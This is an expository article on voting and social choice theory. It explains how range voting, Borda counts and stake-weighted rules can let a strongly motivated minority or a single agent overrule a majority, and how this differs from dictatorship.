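# The majority criterion and dictatorship in voting theory: when one agent with large utilities can override a group

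## Rankings, utilities and ways to combine them

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' preferences into a single decision. Voting theory is the branch that deals with ballots and the rules for counting them. One of its basic standards is the majority criterion, which requires that an option win if more than half the voters rank it first. Another is the absence of a dictator, an agent whose strict preference becomes the group's preference whatever the others prefer.

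How well a rule meets both standards depends a good deal on the information it uses. A group can count how many members prefer each option, or add up how strongly each member prefers it. When it adds up strengths, a few members with strong preferences can outweigh a larger number with weak ones, and sometimes a single member can outweigh all the rest.

### Preference rankings

A preference ranking lists options from best to worst according to one agent. Decision theorists usually require it to be complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. They also require it to be transitive, so an agent who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defends transitivity with the "money pump" argument. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Starting with A, they will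 trade A for B, then B for C, and then pay a small sum to trade C for A. They now have A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat.

We can turn a ranking of finitely many options into numbers by giving better options higher numbers. These numbers are called ordinal utilities, and only their order matters, so 3, 2 and 1 describe the same ranking as 100, 7 and −4. Sums and averages of ordinal utilities are therefore meaningless. Suppose one pair of options has ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another pair has 0 and 5. The first pair has the higher average, 3 compared with 2.5. But replacing the 5 with a 10 preserves the order of all four options and raises the second pair's average to 5, above the first pair's.

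An ordinal ballot has the same limitation because it records only the order in which a voter ranks the options. A voter who ranks A above B may think the difference trivial or enormous, and the ballot is the same either way.

### Cardinal utility

Cardinal utilities are numbers assigned to options so that the differences between them show how strongly an agent prefers one option to another. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard method for obtaining these numbers. It relies on choices between lotteries, so agents don't have to report the strength of their feelings directly. Frank Ramsey had suggested a similar method in 1926.

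Take a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. Say this happens when the chance is 3/4. If we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then Bangkok must have the same utility as the lottery:

u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

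Had she been indifferent at a chance of 1/10, Bangkok would have been only a slight improvement on Amsterdam, compared with what Cardiff offers.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. We could just as well give Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, in which case Bangkok gets 4. The new numbers come from the old ones by the formula u′ = 4u + 1. In general, any two cardinal utility functions for the same preferences are related by

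u′ = au + b, with a greater than zero.

Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. The constant b moves the zero point and a changes the size of the unit, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The transformation preserves ratios between differences, so on both of the traveller's scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three quarters of the step from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

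Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent has a utility function of this kind exactly when its preferences over lotteries meet four conditions: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, mixing the same chance of some third prize into both leaves B at least as good as A.

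Independence is the condition that people most famously violate. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each, so no assignment of utilities fits both preferences. Some philosophers and economists conclude that independence is too strict a test of rationality. For someone with these preferences, the lottery method does not produce a consistent set of numbers to add.

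### Comparing one agent with another

If two travellers both rank Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam, and both are indifferent at a chance of 3/4, their utilities on the 0-to-1 scale are identical. Cardiff need not matter equally to both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out. One may regard it as a dream come true and the other as the best of a bad lot. Each traveller's choices reveal how the gaps between her own utilities compare, but not how her unit of utility compares with anyone else's.

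Judging whether one agent gains more or less than another is an interpersonal comparison, which requires information beyond the agents' lottery choices. Kenneth Arrow, the American economist who founded modern social choice theory, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The economist Amartya Sen disagreed, at least when a planner wants to know which policy does people more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that such comparisons are hard to justify if utilities measure private experience, but easier to defend if they measure access to resources or what people are able to do and be.

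Adding utilities across agents requires a common unit but not a common zero point. Adding 100 to one agent's utility for every option raises every option's total by 100, so the order of the totals stays the same. Multiplying one agent's utilities by 100 increases the differences between options for that agent alone, which can easily change the winner.

### Rules for combining preferences

A voting rule is a function that takes the ballots of all the voters and returns a winner, or several if there is a tie. Some rules return a full ranking of the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* uses an election with 21 voters and four candidates to show how far reasonable rules can diverge:

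| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Under **plurality**, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. Here A wins with 8 votes, against 7 for B and 6 for C, although 13 of the 21 voters rank A last.

The **Borda count** takes its name from the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. With n options, a voter's top choice receives n − 1 points, the next n − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. Another way to put this is that an option gets one point from a voter for every option that voter ranks below it:

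Borda(x) = the sum, over all voters i, of the number of options that i ranks below x.

In the example, B wins with 44 points (7 × 3 + 9 × 2 + 5 × 1). C has 38, A has 24 and D has 20. Borda's rival, the Marquis de Condorcet, would have chosen C, because C beats each of the others in a two-way vote.

Borda points depend only on the order in which a voter ranks the options, so the voter cannot use them to express strength of preference. A first choice always gets one point more than a second choice, whether the voter prefers it slightly or strongly.

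**Range voting**, which some writers call score voting, lets voters set the gaps themselves. Each voter i gives every option x a score sᵢ(x) on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the highest total wins:

Range(x) = s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + sₙ(x), where n is now the number of voters.

The **weighted sum rule** has the same form but works with utilities, and it can count some agents for more than others. It multiplies each agent's utility by a weight wᵢ, adds the results and picks the option with the highest total:

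W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x).

With equal weights and a common unit, this is the classical utilitarian rule of maximizing total welfare. An important difference from range voting is that utilities have no natural ceiling, whereas a voter in a range vote can give an option at most 10 points.

The main theoretical argument for a weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi. As Coulhon and Mongin (1989) state his 1955 result, Harsanyi assumed that each individual and the group have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant, which does not affect which option wins.

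Harsanyi's assumptions do not determine the weights. Keeney (1975), in *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, added conditions that rule out negative weights and require at least two positive ones. If only one agent had a positive weight, that agent would dictate every choice. Choosing among the remaining weights still requires interpersonal comparisons of utility. Keeney supposes that each agent's utilities run from 0 to 1 and asks whoever sets the weights to compare raising one agent's utility from 0 to 1 with raising another's by the same amount. If raising agent 1 from 0 to 0.5 is worth as much as raising agent 2 from 0 to 1, then agent 2's weight is half of agent 1's.

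Multiplying an agent's utilities by ten has the same effect on the outcome as multiplying its weight by ten. A group can therefore give every member a weight of 1 and still treat them very unequally, if one member's utilities are measured in a smaller unit, which makes the numbers larger.

Keeney also gives a reason to hesitate about using a weighted sum. Suppose there are two agents and two gambles. In the first gamble, a coin toss decides which agent gets a utility of 1 and which gets 0. In the second, it decides whether both get 1 or both get 0. Each agent has an expected utility of one half either way, so a weighted sum ranks the gambles equally. Someone who cares about equal treatment might well prefer the second gamble, because both agents always get the same utility.

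### Five agents and two plans

An agent's margin for B over A is its utility for B minus its utility for A. (Writers on elections also use "margin" for the winner's lead in votes.) Margins are convenient because the weighted sum rule ranks B above A exactly when the weighted margins for B over A add up to more than zero.

Suppose five agents score plans A and B from 0 to 10, and a point means the same for each agent. Four mildly prefer A, and the fifth strongly prefers B.

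| | Plan A | Plan B | Margin for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 to 4, each | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Agent 5 | 0 | 10 | +10 |
| Total | 24 | 30 | +6 |

Plurality elects A by four votes to one, and so does the Borda count, which is the same tally when there are only two options. Range voting elects B by 30 points to 24, and so does the weighted sum rule with equal weights. If a point represented a smaller benefit for agent 5 than for the others, range voting would still elect B, but we could no longer infer from the result which plan does more good in total.

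In this example, the option with the highest total utility is not the one the majority prefers. Showing that agent 5 controls the group's decisions would require separate evidence.

Adding scores can overrule a majority even when no single agent controls the result. Suppose three agents again give A 6 and B 5, but the other two give A 5 and B 7. B wins by 29 points to 28, although three of the five agents prefer A. Neither member of the minority could have done this alone. If one of them had given both plans a 5, A would have won by 28 points to 27.

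A dictator's choice can also match the majority's. Suppose the group has a rule that agent 5's favourite plan always wins. If agent 5 and three others want plan A, the group adopts A and the majority gets what it wants. Agent 5 is still a dictator, because the group would have adopted B if agent 5 had wanted B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice defines a dictator as an individual who prevails across all the combinations of preferences that the rule accepts. To show that a rule is a dictatorship, one therefore has to know what it would do with every possible set of ballots, while one set of ballots and its result are enough to show that a decision overruled a majority.

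Agent 5 in the original example is not a dictator by that definition. It wins because its margin of 10 exceeds the other four agents' combined margin of 4, but it would have lost if each of them had preferred A by 3 points, for a combined margin of 12. Agent 5 is better described as a dominant agent, one who outweighs all the others combined on the choices at hand but not in every possible case.

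## The majority criterion and the rules that break it

The majority criterion requires a voting rule to elect an option whenever more than half the voters rank it first. Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, write the condition as n₁(x) > n/2, where n is the number of voters and n₁(x) is the number who rank option x first. Voting theorists call such an option a majority winner. The majority winner must win outright, so a rule that lets another option tie with it also violates the criterion.

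The majority criterion restricts the result only when an option has more than half of the first places; exactly half is not enough. In the 21-voter election in the previous section, no option had the 11 first places needed for a majority, so the rules could choose three different winners without breaking the criterion.

### Related criteria

Three other criteria can apply even when no option has a majority of first places. The Condorcet criterion requires that an option win if it beats each of the others in a two-way vote. Under the mutual majority criterion, if more than half the voters rank every option in a set above every option outside it, the winner must come from that set, even if these voters rank the options within it differently. The majority loser criterion requires that an option lose if more than half the voters rank it last.

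An example from Kondratev and Nesterov, with 100 voters and four options, separates all of these:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 29 | A, B, C, D |
| 28 | B, A, C, D |
| 22 | C, D, A, B |
| 21 | C, D, B, A |

The majority criterion permits any winner here, because no candidate has a majority of first places. C has the most, with 43. The Condorcet criterion permits only A, which beats B by 51 votes to 49 and beats C and D by 57 to 43. The mutual majority criterion permits A or B, since 57 voters rank both of them above C and D. The majority loser criterion excludes only D, which the same 57 voters rank last. Plurality and the Borda count both elect C, which has 186 Borda points to A's 165. Both rules therefore break the Condorcet and mutual majority criteria in this election but satisfy the other two.

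A majority winner beats every other option in a two-way vote, so any rule that satisfies the Condorcet criterion also satisfies the majority criterion. The mutual majority criterion implies both the majority criterion, which is the case where the set of options the majority prefers has one member, and the majority loser criterion, which is the case where that set contains every option but one.

Neither the majority criterion nor the majority loser criterion implies the other. Plurality satisfies the majority criterion but violates the majority loser criterion, since in the 21-voter election it elected A, which 13 voters ranked last. The Borda count violates the majority criterion but never elects a majority loser. With n voters and m options, a majority loser gets no points from more than half the voters and at most m − 1 from each of the rest, so its total is below n(m − 1)/2. The average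 total across all options is n(m − 1)/2, so some other option must score higher.

### May's theorem

When there are only two options and no voter is indifferent, all four criteria amount to the same requirement: the option that more than half the voters prefer must win. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on social choice lists them as follows:

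- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if voters exchange ballots.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if an option is winning or tied and some voters move towards it while nobody else changes, it wins.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side can affect the result. Suppose A and B have equal support and the rule elects A. If every voter switches sides, neutrality requires B to win. But the numbers on each side are the same as before, so anonymity requires A to win. This is a contradiction, so equal support must produce a tie. If one voter who supported B or abstained then votes for A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner, and further votes for A don't change that. By neutrality, the same is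 true of B.

Hansen (2009) gives rules that each break only one of May's conditions. Majority rule with one voter's ballot counted twice breaks only anonymity. A rule under which A needs a two-thirds majority breaks only neutrality. With more than three voters, a rule that makes every non-unanimous vote a tie breaks only positive responsiveness.

May's theorem assumes that each ballot records only a preference for one of two options or indifference between them. Range ballots contain more information, so the theorem does not cover range voting. Range voting could therefore treat all five agents alike in the earlier two-plan example and still adopt plan B when four of them preferred plan A.

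May thought that groups could break larger decisions down into choices between pairs. Arrow objected that this works only if the pairwise results are transitive. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no option beats all the others. Arrow added that with three or more options, both plurality and methods that add up points for rank, such as the Borda count, meet May's conditions. May's theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer majority rule to the Borda count in those elections.

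### Rules that satisfy the criterion

Plurality satisfies the majority criterion because an option with more than half the first places has more than any other option. Instant-runoff voting satisfies it too, because such an option wins at the first count. If no option has more than half, the rule eliminates the option with the fewest first places, transfers each of its ballots to the next remaining option on that ballot, and repeats this until one does.

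Condorcet methods elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, so they also elect any majority winner. They differ in how they handle cycles. Black's rule, for example, uses the Borda count when no option beats all the others.

Instant-runoff voting is not a Condorcet method. In the 21-voter election, it eliminates D and then C, and B beats A by 13 votes to 8, although C would have beaten either A or B in a two-way vote. But it satisfies the mutual majority criterion. When one of the majority's preferred options is eliminated, that majority's ballots for it transfer to another option in the set. If only one option in the set is left, that option has more than half the votes.

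Plurality offers less protection to a majority with several favourites. Suppose a party's supporters rank its two nominees above everyone else but disagree about which is better. Kondratev and Nesterov show that the party needs more than two thirds of the voters to be certain of winning under plurality, because its first-place votes may split evenly between the nominees. With k nominees, it needs more than k/(k + 1). Under instant-runoff voting, more than half is enough for any number of nominees.

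### The Borda count and other scoring rules

Suppose three voters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. The Borda count gives:

A = 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6

B = 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7

C = 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

B wins, although three of the five voters rank A first. Those three each put A one point ahead of B, but the other two rank C between B and A, which puts B two points ahead on their ballots. If C dropped out, every ballot would separate A and B by one point, and A would win 3 to 2.

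A larger majority would have been enough to elect A. Baharad and Nitzan (2002), in *Ameliorating Majority Decisiveness through Expression of Preference Intensity*, studied how far different rules weaken a majority's power in this way. One familiar way to protect minorities is to require a larger majority for a decision, but this usually favours the status quo. Another is to add constitutional limits, which favour the minority. Baharad and Nitzan concluded that scoring rules can limit the majority without favouring either the status quo or the minority.

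A scoring rule gives s₁ points to a voter's first choice, s₂ to the second, and so on down to sₘ for the last. No option gets more points than one ranked above it. Plurality and the Borda count are scoring rules. Baharad and Nitzan regard the points as a restricted way of expressing strength of preference, although voters cannot choose the gaps between the scores.

To find out how large a majority must be before its favourite is safe, we can look at the case that is worst for the favourite. Let a share q of the voters rank A first. In the worst case, they all rank B second, and everyone else ranks B first and A last. The average points per voter are then:

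A: q × s₁ + (1 − q) × sₘ

B: q × s₂ + (1 − q) × s₁

A has the higher score when

q > (s₁ − sₘ) / [(s₁ − sₘ) + (s₁ − s₂)].

For the Borda count, s₁ − sₘ is m − 1 and s₁ − s₂ is 1, so q must exceed (m − 1)/m. This threshold is two thirds with three options, three quarters with four and 90% with ten. Baharad and Nitzan (2003), in *The Borda rule, Condorcet consistency and Condorcet stability*, give the same threshold but count a tie for first place as a success, so a majority of exactly (m − 1)/m is enough.

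The formula gives one half for plurality. It gives a higher figure for any scoring rule that awards more points for second place than for last, so plurality is the only scoring rule that satisfies the majority criterion. Antiplurality is at the other extreme. Each voter rejects one option, and the option with the fewest rejections wins. A first choice is then worth no more than a second choice, and no majority short of unanimity can guarantee that its first choice wins. *How should we score athletes and candidates* (2019) includes the matching result that, among scoring rules, only a generalized form of antiplurality always ranks a majority loser last.

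In a small group, the Borda threshold can be so high that one voter overrides the first choice shared by all the others. Suppose five voters choose among six options. Four rank A first and B second, and the fifth ranks B first and A last. A gets 4 × 5 = 20 points and B gets 4 × 4 + 5 = 21, so B wins. This can happen whenever there are more options than voters. The fifth voter doesn't need an unusually strong preference and has the same points to give as everyone else.

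A majority can improve its chances by coordinating. Its members still rank A first, but they spread the other options evenly over the remaining places, so that each rival gets an average of only (m − 2)/2 points from each of them. If the other voters all rank B first and A last, A wins when

q(m − 1) > q(m − 2)/2 + (1 − q)(m − 1),

which simplifies to q > (2m − 2)/(3m − 2). Baharad and Nitzan give this as the threshold for the Borda count under coordinated strategic voting. It is 57% with three options and 64% with ten, and it approaches two thirds as the number of options grows. A coordinated majority is thus much more powerful than a sincere one, though the Borda count still requires it to have more than half the voters.

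In a later paper, *Is Majority Consistency Possible?*, Baharad and Nitzan propose a way to set the threshold directly. Each voter gives p points to their favourite, −1 to at least one option they reject, and 0 to the rest, including their second choice. The formula above then gives a threshold of (p + 1)/(2p + 1) for any number of options, which is two thirds when p is 1 and three quarters when p is 1/2. They favour 1/2, which gives a rejection twice the weight of an approval. They base this choice on a finding by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people will accept a gamble only if the possible gain is at least twice the possible loss.

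All these thresholds describe worst cases, which may be uncommon. In *Condorcet vs. Borda in Light of a Dual Majoritarian Approach*, Baharad and Nitzan (2010) argue that anyone comparing the Borda count with simple majority rule should consider how often each causes problems. The better choice then depends on the number of voters and options, and on how bad it seems to overrule a majority compared with ignoring a minority.

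### Range voting and approval voting

Range voting can overrule a majority even when its members give their favourite the highest possible score. Suppose four voters give A 10, B 8 and C 0, while a fifth gives B 10 and A and C 0. B wins by 42 points to 40, although 80% of the voters prefer A to both other candidates.

We can find the safe majority by the same worst-case method. Suppose scores are whole numbers from 0 to K, and a share q of the voters score A above every other option. They may put A only one point ahead of B, while everyone else gives B the full K points and A none. A is ahead when

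q × 1 > (1 − q) × K, or q > K/(K + 1).

On a scale from 0 to 10, the majority must exceed 10/11, or about 91%. If exactly ten of eleven voters prefer A, the result can still be a tie. On a scale from 0 to 100, the threshold rises to about 99%. The threshold does not depend on the number of options. Setting K = m − 1 in the formula gives the Borda threshold, because a Borda ballot is a range ballot on which the voter must use each score from m − 1 down to 0 once.

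When voters can use any number on the scale, a majority of any size short of unanimity can lose if its members prefer their candidate by a small enough margin. Suppose 999 voters out of 1,000 prefer A to B by 0.001 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Their combined margin is 0.999 points, which the remaining voter can outweigh by giving B 10 and A 0.

This majority can also defend itself by giving A the maximum score and everything else 0. Since the majority is more than half the voters, A then gets more than half the available points and every rival gets less than half. The table compares the thresholds for sincere and coordinated majorities.

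| Rule | Sincere majority must exceed | Coordinated majority must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality or instant-runoff | 50% | 50% |
| Borda count, 3 options | 67% | 57% |
| Borda count, 10 options | 90% | 64% |
| Range voting, whole numbers 0 to 10 | 91% | 50% |
| Range voting, continuous scale | Only unanimity is safe | 50% |

Range voting thus gives a sincere majority very little security, though a majority that coordinates has as much power as it would under plurality. But the coordinated voters' ballots no longer show how much they like the other options.

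Under approval voting, voters approve as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. Whether it satisfies the majority criterion depends on whether "rank first" refers to voters' preferences or to their ballots. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and B to C, and approve both A and B, while two others approve only B. B wins by five approvals to three, although A is the favourite of three of the five voters, so approval voting fails the criterion if "rank first" refers to preferences.

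If the criterion is about ballots, approval voting passes. A ballot places A above every other option only when the voter approves A alone. If more than half the voters do this, fewer than half can approve any rival, so A wins. Approval voting is also range voting with K = 1, for which the threshold K/(K + 1) is one half. Range voting on a longer scale fails on both readings, while for some rules that compare median scores, the result depends on the definition. Kondratev and Nesterov analyze only rankings and leave the extension to approval voting and other grading systems as an open question.

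### Dictatorial rules

A dictatorial rule also breaks the majority criterion in any group of three or more. Suppose five agents always adopt agent 5's first choice. If the other four rank A first and agent 5 ranks B first, the group adopts B, regardless of how strong any agent's preference is.

Range voting produced the same result in the two-plan example. Someone who knew only the agents' rankings and the group's choice could not tell whether agent 5 won because its preference was strong or because the rule always followed agent 5. With more than two options, the Borda count could also explain the choice, because it can overrule a majority without measuring strength of preference or giving any voter special status.

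One test is to have agents 1 and 5 exchange ballots, which checks May's anonymity condition. Under range voting, the totals are still 30 and 24, so B wins again. Under the dictatorial rule, A wins because agent 5's ballot now favours A. If the result changes, the rule treats the two agents differently, but agent 5 is not necessarily a dictator. Majority rule with agent 5's ballot counted twice can also fail the test, even though the other four agents together can outvote agent 5 by 4 to 2.

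## Strength of preference against numbers

The Borda count, range voting and the weighted sum rule can all overrule a majority. Whether that is a fault depends on what the group wants from its decisions. Someone who wants the greatest total benefit will sometimes want a minority to prevail over a majority that has little at stake, while a person who wants every member to have an equal say may think the majority should win regardless of the stakes.

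### When a sum overrules a majority

Suppose a group is choosing between A and B. More than half its members prefer A and the rest prefer B. Call the size of an agent's margin its stake, whichever option it prefers. With equal weights and a common unit, a sum of utilities elects B exactly when the minority's total stake exceeds the majority's. If the minority is a share p of the group, the condition becomes

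(average minority stake) / (average majority stake) > (1 − p)/p.

To override the majority, a 40% minority needs an average stake more than 1.5 times the majority's. A 10% minority needs more than nine times, and a single agent among a thousand needs more than 999 times.

If all stakes are equal, the left side is 1 and the right side is greater than 1, so the majority's option always has the larger sum. The two rules also nearly always agree in a large group if stakes are unrelated to which side an agent is on. Suppose 600 agents prefer A, 400 prefer B, and we draw each agent's stake at random between 0 and 1. The totals will be about 300 and 200, and the standard deviation of the gap is only about 9, so B has almost no chance of getting the larger total. The rules disagree more often in small groups. With two agents against one and stakes drawn in the same way, the lone agent's stake exceeds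 the other two combined one time in six.

Majority rule and maximising total utility lead to different choices when the minority has much more at stake, or when a few agents have stakes so large that they make up most of the total. *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms* (Eguia and Xefteris, 2019) gives an example in which each agent has a three-quarters chance of valuing A at about −1 and a one-quarter chance of valuing it at about 10. The average is about 1.75 in A's favour, but most agents oppose A. In groups of 1,000 or more, majority rule picks the option with the higher total less than 0.01% of the time.

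### The case for counting strength of preference

One can set out the argument for counting strength of preference as follows:

1. A group's decision should give equal consideration to its members' interests.
2. Some decisions affect a few members much more than the others.
3. We can compare these effects, at least roughly.
4. Effects on different people add up, so a large loss to a few can outweigh a small gain to many.

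Anyone who accepts all four premises has to reject the majority criterion. The fourth is the one that Harsanyi's theorem tries to justify.

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey propose that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, meaning the difference the decision makes to how well their life goes. Feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself entitle someone to more power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes in general elections because they think citizens have comparable stakes in them. In their view, people with no stake should have no vote, which is one reason to let towns decide local matters. The principle also protects individual rights, because nobody else has a comparable stake in what a person thinks or where they live.

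Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a theorem about voting with unequal weights. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option x serves voter i's interests, and let f be an increasing function. For each pair of options, give voter i a weight of

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

and let the heavier side win. The weight for x minus the weight for y is then the sum of f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y)) over all voters, so the winner is always the option with the higher total of f(Iᵢ). If f is the identity, this is the plain sum. A concave f gives priority to people who are badly off. With a square root, for example, a fall from 100 to 81 for one person counts the same as a rise from 4 to 9 for another.

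This method also prevents cycles. Take three agents with the following utilities, and let f be the identity:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Agent 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 5 |

Under simple majority rule, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. When votes are weighted by stake, A beats B by 10 to 4, B beats C by 4 to 3, and A beats C by 10 to 3. Weighting reverses only the result between A and C, where two agents with a combined stake of 3 had outvoted an agent with a stake of 10.

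A natural objection is that a group with this much information could work out the best option without a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. A council may be sure that closing a street matters most to the people who live there, but not know whether they want it closed.

Other supporters of unequal votes disagree about how to set the weights. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion faces serious objections, and defend a different one based on personal autonomy.

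### The case for the majority criterion

Many egalitarians object that unequal votes create a hierarchy. If one person's vote counts twice as much as another's, the first seems to have authority over the second. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* cites the philosophers Niko Kolodny and Elizabeth Anderson for the view that everyone who has a say should have an equal one, but it defends unequal weights, arguing that they need not stop people relating as equals when their stakes differ. Brighouse and Fleurbaey go further, arguing that equal power can be disrespectful because it puts people under the control of others who have little reason to care about the result.

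Giving voters an equal say doesn't by itself imply the majority criterion, since range voting treats all voters alike too. One must also assume that a weak preference should count as much as a strong one, which is the point in dispute.

Majority rule can also leave some people with an equal vote but no influence. If the same 60% of a group wins every decision, the votes of the other 40% never change the outcome. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that majoritarianism conflicts with political equality for this reason. Adding up everyone's stakes would help such a minority only on issues that matter more to its members than to the majority.

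*A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting* (Biard, Diss and Larabi, 2026) suggests another remedy for committees that take two decisions in a row. Anyone on the losing side of the first vote has a full vote in the second, while each winner's vote counts for only a fraction α. Suppose four members of a five-member committee outvote the fifth. If α is 0.6, the four have a combined weight of 2.4 in the second vote and can win again, but if α is 0.2, their weight is 0.8 and the fifth member alone decides. The proposal also gives members a reason to vote against their own interests in the first vote to keep a full vote for the second.

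Another argument for majority rule is that it avoids interpersonal comparisons of utility, since a vote count requires only the direction of each preference. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention Jonathan Riley's argument that simple majority rule is the best approximation to utilitarianism when such comparisons are impossible. But Lehtinen argues in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory* that interpersonal comparisons are legitimate in the theory of voting. If that is right, a group that only counts votes ignores relevant information about how strong its members' preferences are.

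Some standard criteria for voting rules exclude information about strength of preference. Independence of irrelevant alternatives, for example, requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how the agents rank those two. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) objects that this makes rules insensitive to strength of preference, and proposes a weaker condition that still stops a losing candidate from splitting another candidate's vote.

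Majority rule also gives voters no reason to misreport which of two options they prefer, whereas summing reported utilities gives them a reason to exaggerate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey answer that honest voting is still the best strategy once the weights are fixed. This works only if the weights are based on evidence about people's circumstances rather than their own reports. Even then, members would have a reason to overstate their stakes to whoever sets the weights, and that person would have considerable power.

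### Rules between majority and sum

A group need not choose between ignoring stakes and counting them in full. Eguia and Xefteris (2019), in *Social welfare with net utilities*, describe a family of rules that includes both. Let vᵢ be agent i's margin for A over B, which is negative if the agent prefers B. The rule raises the size of each margin to a power ρ, restores its sign and adds the results:

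W = sign(v₁)|v₁|^ρ + sign(v₂)|v₂|^ρ + … + sign(vₙ)|vₙ|^ρ.

A wins if W is positive and B wins if it is negative.

Eguia and Xefteris prove that a continuous way of ranking sets of margins must take this form if it meets five further conditions. Two are anonymity and neutrality, as in May's theorem. Monotonicity requires A to do better when every agent's margin for A rises. Separability requires that an agent whose margin is the same in two sets have no effect on how those sets compare. Scale invariance requires the ranking to stay the same when we multiply all the margins by the same positive number.

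Separability and anonymity make W a sum in which the same function is applied to every agent's margin. Scale invariance makes that function a power, with the same exponent ρ for margins on both sides. Without neutrality, the rule could also multiply the terms for margins against A by a constant, after applying the power. If that constant were 2 and ρ were close to 0, A would need about two thirds of the votes.

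The effect of ρ is easy to see in the earlier example of five agents, where four prefer plan A by 1 point and agent 5 prefers plan B by 10:

| ρ | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 1.02 | A |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.16 | A |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | B |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | B |

The winner changes where 10^ρ = 4, at a ρ of about 0.6.

As ρ approaches 0, |v|^ρ approaches 1 for every nonzero margin. W then approaches the number of agents who prefer A minus the number who prefer B, which gives majority rule. When ρ is 1, W is the sum of the margins.

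When ρ is very large, the agent with the largest stake decides the result. Dividing every term by that agent's |v|^ρ turns the agent's own term into 1 or −1. Each of the other terms becomes a fraction raised to a high power, so it shrinks towards zero. If the stakes are similar, ρ may have to be very high. If the four agents preferred A by 9 points instead of 1, agent 5 would prevail only when (10/9)^ρ exceeded 4, which requires a ρ above 13.

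Raising each agent's stake to a power ρ between 0 and 1 before adding them up makes it harder for one agent to dominate, but never impossible. An agent facing n − 1 opponents, each with a stake of 1, wins if its own stake exceeds (n − 1)^(1/ρ). Against 1,000 opponents, it needs a stake of more than 1,000 under the plain sum (ρ = 1) and more than a million when ρ is 1/2.

Powers other than 1 can produce cycles when there are more than two options. Suppose three agents rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, and each assigns utilities of 2, 1 and 0 to its first, second and third choices. Two agents prefer A to B by 1 and the third prefers B to A by 2, so W is 2 − 2^ρ. This is positive when ρ is below 1, so A beats B, and by symmetry B beats C and C beats A. When ρ is above 1, the cycle reverses. When ρ is 1, all three pairs tie. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights avoid cycles because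 they transform each person's interests before taking the difference between two options rather than after.

Eguia and Xefteris also show how a large group could apply one of these rules without asking anyone to report a utility. Members buy votes, and the group divides each member's payment equally among the others. If x votes cost x^k, the price of an additional vote is proportional to x^(k−1). Members who buy votes until this price equals the value of one more vote to them will buy a number proportional to their stake raised to the power 1/(k − 1). With a quadratic price (k = 2), votes are proportional to stakes, so the group decides by the plain sum of stakes. As k rises, the result approaches majority rule, and as k falls towards 1, the member with the largest stake decides.

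Because votes cost money, members can no longer claim a large stake for free. But rich members may buy more votes simply because they can spare the money. Eguia and Xefteris suggest charging them more per vote, which requires the group to know how wealthy each member is.

### Measuring the cost of each rule

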